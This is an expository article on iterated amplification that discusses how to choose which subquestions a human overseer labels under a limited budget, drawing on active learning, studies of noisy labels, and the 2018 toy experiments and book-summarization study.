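# Choosing which questions the human answers when training a model by iterated amplification

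## How iterated amplification trains a model, and where the human comes in

Iterated amplification is a method for training a machine learning model on questions too hard for any person to answer alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Ordinary training needs a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. For example, a program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can directly score a plan for a city's transit system, because nobody can take in the whole problem. Waiting to see how the trains run would take ten years and yield one data point.

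In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model, and combines their answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. This makes its copies more useful for harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Many authors call the method iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

The person can answer only a tiny share of the questions that come up in training, so someone or some program has to choose which ones. Almost no published experiment with the method has tested a rule for choosing them.

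The *overseer* (H) is the human whose answers define what the model should learn, or a program standing in for that human. The *learner* (X) is the model being trained, which answers a question in one step. A *label* is any response the overseer gives for training, such as an answer, a way of splitting a question, or a comparison of two answers.

### Splitting 384 × 19

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explain the method with long multiplication. Suppose the learner can already add, and has learned single-digit products and multiplication by 10. It cannot yet do 384 × 19. The overseer can split that product into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and can split each of those again:

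```
384 × 19 = 7,296
├─ 300 × 19 = 5,700
│  ├─ 300 × 10 = 3,000
│  └─ 300 × 9  = 2,700
└─ 84 × 19  = 1,596
   ├─ 80 × 19  = 1,520
   └─ 4 × 19   = 76
```

This is the top of a *subquestion tree*. The original question is the root, and the splitting stops at the leaves, which are questions that can be answered without help, such as 300 × 10.

In *amplification*, the overseer answers a question by asking copies of the learner subquestions and combining their answers. In *distillation*, the learner is trained to give in one step the answer that the slower amplified system reached. The two steps alternate, moving up the tree from easier questions to harder ones. For example, the learner learns 4 × 19 from an answer built out of 4 × 10 and 4 × 9. Once it can do products of that size in one step, it can help with 84 × 19, and then with 384 × 19.

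Nobody has to work through the full tree for a large problem, which matters because the number of calls to the learner can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But Evans and colleagues acknowledge that no general method can compress an exponentially large tree into a single call. For example, a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one step, even from correct answers. Evans and colleagues are optimistic because AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, compresses an enormous tree of possible moves into one network and plays very well, though not perfectly.

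### One round of training

In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, training starts from a *question distribution*, written D, which fixes the probability of drawing each question. The program draws a question and the overseer works through it with the learner's help, asking a fixed number k of subquestions and then giving a final answer. With k = 2, a round that starts from 384 × 19 looks like this:

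| Step | What happens | Human response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program draws 384 × 19 from D | none |
| 2 | The overseer picks a subquestion, 300 × 19 | **yes** |
| 3 | The learner returns 5,700 | none |
| 4 | The overseer picks another, 84 × 19 | **yes** |
| 5 | The learner returns 1,596 | none |
| 6 | The overseer combines them into 7,296 | **yes** |
| 7 | The human predictor (H'), a second model, trains on the overseer's three decisions | none |
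| 8 | H' takes the overseer's place and, with the learner, answers many more questions from D | none |
| 9 | The learner trains on the resulting questions and answers | none |

Each question requires k + 1 human responses, which is three here. In practice, collecting the overseer's decisions, training H', generating answers and training the learner all happen in parallel.

The overseer has to give H' fresh examples throughout training, not just at the start, because each stage produces subanswers of a kind that did not exist at the stage before. Early on, the learner's answers are random, so the subanswers are useless and the overseer can answer only questions a person can answer unaided. Once the learner has learned those simple answers, the overseer can do slightly better by splitting questions into subquestions, and the learner then learns from these improved answers.

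OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the human's role more plainly. People first demonstrate very small tasks, such as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. They then split somewhat larger tasks into pieces that the trained system can handle. For example, they split "defend these servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact. This is the plan for real use, but no human took part in the 2018 experiments. Instead, the overseer was a hand-written algorithm that split five kinds of toy problem, including finding the shortest path through a graph.

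### Why the human is the bottleneck

A tree in which every question has two subquestions, and which runs ten levels below the root, has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 nodes. If a person handled all of them, they would give three responses for each of the 1,023 questions above the bottom row and one for each of the 1,024 questions in it, or 4,093 responses in all. At a minute per response, a single top-level question would take about 68 hours, and training uses a great many top-level questions.

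Distillation removes most of this load because the learner answers the subquestions. The human predictor removes most of the rest. Christiano and colleagues report that, on their toy problems, ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answer to every training question, needed tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification needed between 6,000 calls to the overseer (evaluating expressions) and 24,000 (shortest paths), and the learner performed nearly as well. At a minute per call, 24,000 calls would take one person ten forty-hour weeks, while ten million would take about eighty years.

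The saving is real, but this setting makes it easier to achieve. A programmer can write the rule for splitting a shortest-path problem in a few lines, so a model has little to learn when it imitates that rule. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more examples, because imitating a person who splits questions about transit policy may take a high-quality language model.

The same limit appears in more recent work on other kinds of training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, consider tasks where a human expert could still judge a model's outputs, but the model produces too many too quickly for the expert to keep up. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan alignment experiments, with a stronger language model in the expert's role. Training directly on the expert's scores took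 on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. At five minutes per 1,000-word story, a person would need over 8,000 hours to grade that many.

### The selection problem

Suppose, then, that the overseer can give B responses and no more. A *selection rule* is the procedure that decides which questions go to the overseer. It picks a set S of questions, where each question q costs c(q) responses and the total cost stays within B. Training with the overseer's responses to S produces a learner, X_S. The problem is to choose S so as to minimise

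E[ loss(Q, X_S(Q)) ], with Q drawn from D,

where the loss is zero for a right answer, small for a harmless slip and large for a serious error. In the multiplication example c(q) is 3 for a product that the overseer splits in two, so 3,000 responses buy 1,000 complete splits. The rule need not fix S in advance. It can look at the responses so far before it picks the next question.

In the standard machine learning version of this problem, there is a pool of unlabelled examples and a fixed annotation budget, and the task is to choose which examples to label so that the model performs as well as possible when the budget runs out. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how language models have changed the field, starts from this setup.

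Iterated amplification makes the problem harder because a label affects the learner only indirectly. The label trains H', which then helps generate many training answers, and those shape the subanswers for harder questions. If the learner had returned 1,496 for 84 × 19 and the overseer had missed the error, the answer to 384 × 19 would have been 100 too low, and the learner would have trained on it. Outside toy problems, nobody can compute the loss either, because there would be little reason to use amplification if an answer key existed.

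The formula also takes D as given. Christiano and colleagues leave its construction to the system's designer, but point out that it must cover the subquestions as well as the questions people care about. The method also assumes that splitting a question helps. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) groups iterated amplification with other methods that break a task apart to route only the hard pieces, and treats which tasks break up usefully as an open question.

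Christiano saw early on that a selection rule was needed. His essay *Efficient feedback*, on the explanatory writing website Arbital, considers a question-answering system that learns from human ratings of its answers. In image classification, researchers can label a set of pictures once and train any number of models on it. Ratings can't be reused this way, because they apply to the answers one particular system gave, and the system gives different answers as it changes. It may also encounter different situations. For example, users ask a chatbot clarifying questions or complain about its mistakes in ways that don't appear in any collection of ordinary human dialogue.

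Because human feedback is so expensive, Christiano wanted to collect it where it would be most informative, rather than on every case or a random subset. He listed this as one of several remedies, along with training a model to predict the human's ratings and making better use of unlabelled data. His essay gives no rule for finding the informative cases, because he leaves that problem to an existing field.

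### Active learning and the random baseline

The field is called *active learning*, and it studies training in which the learning system helps choose which examples people label. According to the standard introduction, Settles's *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2009), the field's central hypothesis is that a system that chooses its own data can perform better with less training. Settles distinguishes three settings, and *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) still uses the same division.

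In *pool-based* active learning, the system scores a large collection of unlabelled examples, or a sample of it, by how informative a label would be, and sends the highest-scoring ones to a person. For iterated amplification, the pool could be every subquestion that arose in the past day's training. The fit is imperfect because the pools Settles describes usually stay fixed, while the subquestions in amplification change as the learner and H' change.

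In *stream-based* active learning, examples arrive one at a time, and the system must decide immediately whether to request a label for each one. Amplification fits this setting while the program is working through a tree of questions. The overseer's second subquestion may depend on the answer to the first, so if a human is to answer 300 × 19, the program should request that answer before continuing.

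The remaining setting is *query synthesis*, in which the system composes new questions. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which a network learning to read handwriting generated images for people to identify, but many of them showed hybrid shapes that were not characters. Query synthesis worked much better when no human had to interpret the query. A robot that designed and ran its own yeast experiments spent a hundredth of what randomly generated experiments would have cost. Language models have probably removed much of the difficulty for text, since they write readable questions. Xia and colleagues describe one system that composes new prompts where a group of models disagrees and sends them to human annotators. Iterated amplification already depends on composed questions, because each subquestion has to be composed.

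A selection rule is usually judged by whether it beats a *random baseline*, which means labeling the same number of examples drawn at random. Settles illustrates the comparison with a program that sorts newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey. After 30 labels, its accuracy was 0.810 when it chose the posts it was least certain about and 0.730 when the posts were chosen at random. A comparison at a single number of labels can mislead, so researchers plot accuracy against the number of labels and check whether one curve stays above the other for most of its length. In this example, the curve for uncertain posts stayed above the random one for all of the first 100 labels. The example is an easy one, though, because it has only two categories with one boundary between them, and every post is labeled correctly.

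Christiano and colleagues chose the overseer's questions by random draws from D, so their 6,000 to 24,000 calls show how many the baseline needs on easy problems. The program began with small instances, made them larger whenever the learner reached 85% accuracy, and drew half of its questions at the current size and the rest from a spread of sizes. Anyone who compares a selection rule with "random" questions has to state which random draw they mean. A uniform draw from the 2,047 nodes of the ten-level tree, for example, picks a leaf about half the time and almost never picks the root.

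The random choice can also be made separately for each decision. The simple version of Christiano's ALBA, a 2016 proposal that preceded the experiments, asks for labels with a small fixed probability. His essay *Human in counterfactual loop*, on Arbital, describes a similar rule for supervising an autonomous system. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it predicts what a person would say and acts on that prediction, whether or not it consults the person. It consults them with a probability of, say, 0.001%. At that rate, a person would give about one response for every 24 ten-level trees, since each tree needs 4,093 responses.

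Choosing the human's questions at random is a crude way to use human attention, since an easy question is as likely to reach the person as a baffling one. But the predictor has no advance information about which cases the person will see, and those cases are a fair sample of all the system's decisions, so the predictor's error rate on them estimates its overall error rate. A rule that favors hard cases loses this advantage, because it produces a skewed sample whose error rate can't be used directly as an estimate of the overall rate.

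### Human answers and machine computation

A different choice, often described in similar words, is how much computation to spend on each question. Evans and colleagues propose a project in which a program makes this choice. It can use the learner's quick answer, which takes one call, or run the slower amplified process, which takes up to n calls. There is no point in running the slow process on a class of problems the learner already answers perfectly. The decision involves no human responses. Evans and colleagues mention active learning separately, in one sentence, as something one could also apply during training.

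The method's name adds to the confusion because it is also used for a different process. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, Deep Cogito uses "iterated distillation and amplification" for a loop in which a model spends more computation to find better solutions and then learns to reproduce the improved reasoning. The resource to ration in that loop is computing time.

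If the learner has low confidence in its answer to 84 × 19, a program could use that as a signal either to split the question further or to ask a person. Splitting is enough for multiplication, because the rules of arithmetic settle the answer. But whether a city should accept a costlier tram line in return for fewer delays depends partly on what people value, and in iterated amplification the learner has no source for that except the overseer's own decisions. More computation can work out the cost and the delays, but it cannot replace a judgement the overseer has never given.

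## What the human is asked to supply

A budget of B counts every response equally, but responses can take very different amounts of work and train different models. For 384 × 19, a person can work out the whole answer, 7,296, alone. The person can instead do a single step, such as naming 300 × 19 as the next thing to find out, or adding 5,700 and 1,596 once both products are known. A third option is to compare two finished answers, 7,296 and 7,196, and mark the better one.

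### Full answers, steps and comparisons

To give a full answer, the human has to do the whole task. Full answers are the easiest labels to use, because the learner can train on them directly. But people can give them only for questions they can handle alone, which in iterated amplification are the leaves of the tree of subquestions.

A step takes less work, and the overseer can supply one much higher up the tree by using the learner's subanswers. Christiano and colleagues sketch how this might work for choosing between two transit designs. The overseer asks about usefulness, cost and risks, then splits each of those again, so that cost becomes construction, maintenance, disruption and so on. The overseer doesn't need to find the ideal subquestions. If ten copies of the learner working together do 10% better than one copy alone, the learner can still improve by imitating the result.

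Combining the subanswers needs more care than splitting the question, because the model learns the overseer's value judgements mostly from the labels on combining steps. If the whole labelling budget went to splits, the model would learn how to break down a question about transit but would learn little about what the overseer wants from a transit system.

People can compare short answers quickly. In a later OpenAI project on summarizing books, they compared two summaries much faster than they could write one. But a comparison isn't an answer the learner can copy, so comparisons are usually used to train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. The learner then trains to score well with that model. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important uses of amplification would work through a reward model, although in their experiments the learner imitated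 answers. A comparison also doesn't show how to produce a better answer. If the learner offers 7,196 and 7,096, the overseer can mark 7,196 as closer, but the correct product still doesn't appear in the data.

People can also rewrite the program that splits a task into steps, rather than label individual questions. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes a workflow in which people trace a bad result from a program of language model calls back to the step that caused it, then change how the program splits the task. One rewrite affects every later question, so it seems a very efficient use of people's time, though essentially all the splitting programs built by then were fairly simple, even those that made hundreds of calls. Rewriting suits tasks where somebody can state the rule for splitting, but labels on steps work better when the overseer knows what to do on seeing a case and couldn't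 write the rule down.

### Information per second

To compare labels that take different amounts of effort, one needs a common measure. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, propose one for a much simpler problem. A program has to learn which words people find positive ("healthy") and which they find negative ("scary"). It represents each word as a point in a space of 300 dimensions, and it has to find the boundary, θ, that separates the positive words from the negative ones. For a type of query q with reply o, the measure is

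R = I(θ; o | q) / E[cost(q)].

The numerator is the information gained, which is the average reduction in the program's uncertainty about θ, in bits. The denominator is the expected time, in seconds. A reply of "positive" or "negative" provides at most one bit on average, and only if the program gave both replies equal probability. If it gave one of them a probability of 95%, the maximum is about 0.29 bits.

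Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared ordinary labeling with two richer queries. In the first, the person picks the most positive (or most negative) word from a set and labels it. In the second, the person ranks the whole set and marks where the positive words end. Four words can be ranked in 24 ways, with five places to put the mark, so there are 120 possible replies and each can carry at most log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits. The times in the last column are the product of the two columns before it.

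| Query | Most bits per reply | Seconds per reply | Replies needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the divide | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs about 85% fewer replies than labelling, but most of that advantage disappears when the two are compared by time, and ranking four words then does slightly worse than picking one of them. Longer rankings do better. With the interface that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested, the best query by their measure was ranking ten words, and choosing queries this way cut the total time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. When they assumed different response times, the best query became picking one of two words. The replies were simulated from existing crowd ratings, and only the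 timings came from an experiment with live participants, 83 for picking and 63 for ranking.

These numbers can't safely be applied to amplification, where the model must learn how a person splits and combines questions, which nobody can write down as a boundary in a space of points. A reply can also contain a lot of information that has no effect on the learner's errors, such as the overseer's taste in wording. Counting the human's minutes is still worthwhile. In the selection problem, c(q) counted three responses for any question split in two, whatever they involved. But naming 300 × 19 takes a moment, while the last response to a transit question requires reading every subanswer first.

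### The human predictor

The 2018 system collects only steps. For each question the overseer works through, the program saves a transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A). The overseer writes the subquestions Q₁ to Q_k and the final answer A, and the learner writes the subanswers A₁ to A_k. H' learns to predict each of the overseer's entries from the entries before it.

The multiplication example gives the transcript (384 × 19, 300 × 19, 5,700, 84 × 19, 1,596, 7,296). Three of its six entries come from the overseer, and all three are used to train H'. X trains only on answers that H' and X produce together, never on anything the human wrote. So asking the human for a label "during distillation" usually means teaching H'. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) allows for the same arrangement, noting in a footnote that the amplified answer need not always involve an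 actual human.

A selection rule that sends the human every question X gets wrong will use some of the human's answers on questions where H' has nothing to learn. Suppose the system gets 384 × 19 wrong because X returned 1,496 for 84 × 19. H' asked the right subquestions and added correctly, so a human response to 384 × 19 would only confirm what H' already does. X needs more training on smaller products, and H' can generate that training without human help. If H' had instead asked for 300 × 19 and 84 × 9, the fault would be in the splitting, and a single correction might improve every product that H' handles. Both failures end in a wrong product, so the final answer alone doesn't show which one occurred.

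H' also has a smaller job than X. In the shortest-path task, X has to process a network of 64 points and 128 connections and output a distance in one step. H' receives only a question and a few answers, not the whole network, and has to produce the next question or the final answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore expected H' to need far less data than X.

### The 2018 experiment

The hand-written overseer's workload varied fourfold across the five toy tasks, whose instances grew from size 8 to size 64 during training.

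| Task | Typical question | How the program splits it | Overseer queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up if a shuffle is repeated k times? | Do half the repetitions, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of x in a list of definitions? | Look up x, then evaluate the two variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the connected group containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
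| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first stop on the route, then ask the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries matching `0**1**` add up to? | Fill the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

To find where x lands after 13 shuffles, for example, the program asks where it lands after six, asks where that element lands after six more, and looks up one last shuffle. The rule takes two lines, one for even numbers of shuffles and one for odd. The splits for union find and shortest path are more complicated. To find the first stop on a route, the program has to compare candidate stops and reject inconsistent answers. Those two tasks also needed the most queries, as one would expect if the number of queries depends on how hard the overseer's behaviour is to imitate.

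These counts are far smaller than the tens of millions of examples that ordinary supervised learning needed, but X still learned from something like tens of millions of answers. H' and X produced those answers, about a thousand or more for every query to the overseer. A run lasted at least 100,000 batches of 50 problem instances, and by the end each instance came with 64 or 128 questions. At 64 questions per instance, that makes 320 million training examples. X trained on each pair of question and answer about ten times, so there were roughly 32 million different pairs, or somewhat fewer because the early batches were smaller.

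The experiment gives no evidence that choosing the questions well contributed to this saving, because the program drew them at random. The saving came from the kind of thing the program asked for. The designers did choose the odds of the random draw in advance. In wildcard search, the program first picked how many stars the expression would have, from one to six, and then filled in the rest. The expression with six stars therefore came up one time in six, far more often than if the program had drawn evenly from all 665 expressions with at least one star. The designers set these odds to cover the subquestions, which is sensible, but they reported no comparison with other odds, so nobody can tell how many queries this choice saved.

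Dividing ten million by 24,000 also gives a misleading ratio, because the ten million labels are finished answers, while the 24,000 are queries about how to split questions and combine answers. In these toy tasks, the ratio may understate how much human work amplification saves, since a person would need far longer to trace a route through 64 points than to name the next subquestion. On a transit question, though, a combining step could take an hour. It is also unclear whether each query in the table is a single decision. If it is, 24,000 queries cover between 2,400 and 8,000 shortest-path questions, since answering one question in these tasks took between 3 and 10 calls to H'.

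Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more queries, but they still think learning to split questions will usually take less work than learning to answer them, because splitting with the learner's help is strictly easier than solving the task without it. That is a fair point about the difficulty for a person, but it doesn't show that a model can learn the person's way of splitting from a modest number of examples. They also say their experiments provide no evidence about whether messy, real-world splits can be learned. The toy tasks had a further advantage, because when the overseer asked for a basic fact, such as whether two points are connected, the program supplied the correct answer without consulting X.

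### When the overseer is wrong

Unlike the hand-written overseer, people make mistakes. If a tree has 100 steps and each fails independently 1% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of trees contain at least one error. Some errors are harmless, but in a task like multiplication almost any error makes the final answer wrong.

One remedy is to repeat each step and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with language models on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that takes over a million moves with twenty disks. At each move they sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

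pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 2, the vote is wrong about once in 9,800 steps. The share of 100-step trees with an error drops from 63% to 1%, and each step takes just over two answers on average. Using this method for human labels would roughly double the labeling budget, which seems worthwhile for the reduction in errors.

Voting works only if the mistakes are independent and the right answer is the most likely one at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested a similar vote on a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. The language models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few hard moves they were wrong more than half the time, and in the same way each time. No amount of voting helped on those moves. With p = 0.4 and k = 5, the formula gives the right answer only a 12% chance of winning, so voting makes things worse. People have hard steps too. Someone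 who misunderstands how to treat a carried digit will probably make the same mistake when asked again.

In amplification, an overseer's mistake also affects X only through training, and it is not obvious whether training spreads mistakes or removes them. The 2018 results give some reason for worry. Christiano and colleagues report that X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. That system was slightly less accurate on each level of questions than X was on the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. These losses could add up over many levels.

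Richard Möhn studied the problem directly in 2020 by making the overseer in the 2018 system fail some of the time. In one encouraging result from his first report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, the learner, X, became more reliable than its overseer. Möhn's "overseer" is the amplified system, H' working with X, which produces the answers that X trains on, so X had a lower failure rate than its training data.

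A likely explanation is that the failures were scattered. If a tenth of the recorded answers to 7 × 8 are random numbers, 56 is still by far the most common, and a model that gives the most probable answer will give 56. This would not help with a mistake the overseer makes every time, because then the data contain no evidence of the right answer. Möhn acknowledges that the model was tiny and the tasks were easy, so the experiments were quick but gave few insights. Apart from this one result, the findings either confirmed what Möhn already understood about the code or were useless because of mistakes in the set-up. The larger aim was to learn whether a version of iterated amplification trained by reinforcement learning needs an explicit mechanism, such as voting, to keep failures from building up, and one small success with supervised learning can't settle that.

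### Asking the same question twice

With a fixed budget, every repeated question means one new question fewer. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, worked out when the trade is worth it for questions with two possible answers, assuming that new questions are free and all workers are equally accurate. For a given total number of labels, their upper limit on the trained model's extra error is proportional to

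√r / (1 − 2β).

Here r is the number of labels per question, and β is the average probability that those labels together assign to the wrong answer. Raising r leaves fewer different questions, which increases the numerator, but it also makes each answer more reliable, which lowers β. For workers who are right 90% of the time, the fraction is 1.56 with one label per question and 1.93 with three, so asking new questions is better. For workers who are right 75% of the time, it is 4.0 with one label and 3.3 with three, so repeating questions is better. Single labels are best when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

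That threshold comes from a worst-case limit, and in practice the threshold depends on how the labels are used. In experiments on image recognition, Khetan and colleagues found single labels best even with far less accurate workers. Their training method identifies unreliable workers without repeated questions by comparing each worker's labels with the model's predictions. With a more standard method of combining labels, five labels per image did better than one.

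Several experiments in ordinary active learning support the same conclusion about noise. In *ActiveLab* (2023), a program that could request another label for an example gained more from doing so when the annotators were less accurate. In *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), Forhad and Shi set aside 20% of a fixed budget for relabeling. Even when they chose the repeats at random, this visibly helped a program that chose its own examples, which is especially vulnerable to wrong labels. It made little difference to a program trained on randomly chosen examples. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), methods designed for error-prone annotators beat methods that chose examples only for how informative they were.

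Forhad and Shi also argue that asking one annotator repeatedly is equivalent to asking several annotators with the same average error rate. This holds only if the annotator's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. They concede that real errors may be correlated and treat their model as a first approximation. It is probably a poor approximation for an overseer handling hard questions, and reading time makes the problem worse. If a transit question takes twenty minutes to read and one minute to decide, a second decision from the same reader takes only one more minute but will most likely repeat the first. A second reader is a much better check but requires another twenty-one minutes, as much time as a new question.

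Comparing the overseer's responses with those of the human predictor, H', can show which ones to repeat, with less effort than repeating them all. Suppose an overseer who is right 99% of the time gives 1,000 responses, and H' is right 95% of the time and errs independently. The two will disagree on about 59 responses, which include nine or ten of the overseer's ten mistakes. Checking those 59 again takes 6% more effort, whereas repeating everything would take 100% more. This method misses any mistake that H' has already learned from the overseer, because the two then agree.

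Comparing answers also works better for some steps than for others. Two people adding 5,700 and 1,596 should get the same number, and if they don't, at least one of them is wrong. But one person may split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, while another asks for 384 × 20 and subtracts 384, and both are right. Meyerson and colleagues counted votes only when answers matched exactly, which is fine for moving disks, and suggest that a language model could judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. That wouldn't help here, because the two splits are different methods. To find out whether a split is faulty, someone has to follow it through to a final answer and check that answer.

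## Which part of the tree of subquestions to label

People can label questions at any level of the tree, from a leaf such as 300 × 10 up to the top-level question, 384 × 19. A designer who can collect only a few thousand responses has to decide how to divide them among the levels and in what order to collect them. The best guide so far is a study in which people labeled parts of trees for whole novels, though it compared very few alternatives.

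### Coverage

Wherever the human's labels go, the question distribution D must include every subquestion that the overseer may ask, a property called *coverage*. In symbols, if D(q) > 0 and the overseer may ask q′ while answering q, then D(q′) > 0. The condition also applies to q′, so it extends down to the leaves. Christiano and colleagues require coverage because X trains only on questions from D. If D contained only three-digit products, X would never train on 4 × 19 and would return useless answers whenever H' asked for that product.

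In practice, a subquestion needs a reasonable probability of being drawn, not just one above zero. In the 2018 shuffle task, the number of repetitions, k, runs from 2 to 63, and each split halves it. A question with k = 50 leads to 25, 12, 6 and 3, and every such chain passes through 2 or 3. If k had been drawn evenly, those two values would have come up about 3% of the time, and values of 32 and above, which never occur as subquestions, more than half the time. Christiano and colleagues instead picked one of five ranges first (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63) and then a value within it, so 2 or 3 came up a fifth of the time.

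That was easy because the designers knew every subquestion in advance. But a person comparing two transit designs may ask something nobody foresaw. A program could add each new subquestion to the pool that D draws from, but X would still be unprepared the first time that subquestion came up. Making D very broad has a drawback too, because D also determines how X divides its limited capacity among questions.

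Coverage applies to the questions X trains on, but the human can label far fewer questions than that. For the rest, H' has to generalize from the steps it has seen. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves when this is safe for a closely related kind of model. This *recursive model* opens a fresh context for each subproblem, sees nothing outside it, and passes only the answer back. If the model handles a subproblem correctly in training, it will handle the same subproblem correctly inside any larger problem, because it reads the same text. The proof doesn't cover subproblems that never appeared in training.

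H' also receives only a question and the subanswers so far, so once it has learned a step, it should be able to repeat it in any tree where exactly the same step occurs. Whether it can handle new steps is an empirical question.

### Labeling from the leaves upward

A label near the top of the tree depends on the answers below it. Suppose a combining step uses 12 subanswers, and the learner gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all 12 are right is p¹², which is 89% when p is 0.99, 28% when p is 0.9, and 0.02% when p is 0.5. At p = 0.5, a person who labeled 1,000 such steps would probably never see one with all 12 subanswers right.

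Labels on steps like these teach H' to cope with nonsense that will disappear once the learner improves. The hand-written overseer from 2018 answered "?" when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Christiano and colleagues left those answers out when they measured whether X was ready for larger problems, because X could easily predict a "?" without having mastered anything.

Leaf labels avoid this problem, and they raise p for everything above. Splits are a partial exception to the upward order, because the first subquestion doesn't depend on any subanswer. For 384 × 19, 300 × 19 is a sensible first subquestion whether or not the learner can answer it yet. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) studied language models that break up a long text and call copies of themselves on the pieces. The models often recovered from a bad first split, but the first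 split still mattered for overall performance, and showing the models example runs improved both. It may therefore help to label some splits near the top early and leave the combining steps for later.

Researchers studying chains of models reached a similar rule long before. Roth and Small (2008), in *Active Learning for Pipeline Models*, worked on a three-stage system that finds names in text and the relations between them. Their method chose labels for the whole chain rather than for each stage separately, and it needed significantly less labeled data. Thomas, Coustaty and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Cascaded Object Detection*, conclude from it that labeling should favor the early stages until they work reliably, then shift to the later ones.

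Thomas and colleagues turn this into a formula for a two-stage system that first finds a table on a page and then identifies its rows and columns. If a₁ and a₂ are the two stages' current scores, between 0 and 1, the weights on the stages are proportional to

w₁ = 1 − a₁ and w₂ = (1 − a₂) × a₁.

With a₁ = 0.3 and a₂ = 0.2, finding tables gets 74% of the weight. Once a₁ reaches 0.95 and a₂ reaches 0.6, its share falls to 12%. The weights affect which documents people label next.

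The method that used this formula beat a version that treated both stages alike on three of four document collections, but the two differed in other ways too, so the formula may not be the reason. The case for working upward is also stronger in amplification, because an overseer who sees only bad subanswers may give a bad label. By contrast, a person marking rows and columns can see the real table, so the label is correct even if the first stage would have missed that table.

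### The book summarization study

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues used an upward order with human labelers in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model summarizes each one. The model then summarizes those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book. A typical tree has about 200 leaves, 20 nodes on the level above, and two smaller levels on top.

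Because the program made every split, people labeled only the leaf answers and the steps that combined answers. For some nodes, a labeler wrote a summary, called a *demonstration*, and for others the labeler picked the better of two summaries written by the model. The study also left out part of amplification, because it did not train a model to summarize a whole book in one step.

Wu and colleagues started with labels for the *first leaves*, the passages under the first node of the second level. Once those summaries looked reasonable, they added that node, which together with its leaves makes up the *first subtree*, and then moved to the full tree. They wanted to avoid spending human time on nodes whose inputs were still implausible. They also knew that each round of training changes the model's summaries, so the nodes above receive inputs unlike any used in training. They didn't measure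 this effect systematically, but generally found that more training on leaves improved the summaries one level up.

In the full-tree phase, the program drew a depth at random and then a node at that depth. This differs greatly from drawing all nodes with equal probability. Take a smaller tree with 1 root, 12 middle nodes and 144 leaves, and suppose people label 3,000 nodes drawn from many such trees:

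| Level | Nodes per tree | Chance per draw, all nodes equal | Expected labels | Chance per draw, depth first | Expected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 1 in 157 | 19 | 1 in 3 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 12 | 12 in 157 | 229 | 1 in 3 | 1,000 |
| Leaves | 144 | 144 in 157 | 2,752 | 1 in 3 | 1,000 |

If every question is equally likely to be labeled, the model gets 19 examples of the final combining step, which is probably too few if that step needs a separate skill. Drawing the depth first, then a question at that depth, fixes this but uses two thirds of the labels on steps that make up 8% of the model's work. A designer can also set the probability of each depth anywhere between these two, and the right setting depends on how much the depths differ.

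For summarizing books, models trained on only the first subtree, which is 11 to 14 nodes out of more than 220, seem to do about as well as models trained on the full tree. Wu and colleagues tested both on 40 popular books published in 2020. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the others from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but the average was still far below that of human summaries. On a standard set of book summaries, the larger first-subtree model scored slightly higher than the full-tree model for words shared with the reference summaries (43.2 against 41.5), but slightly lower on a measure of similar meaning.

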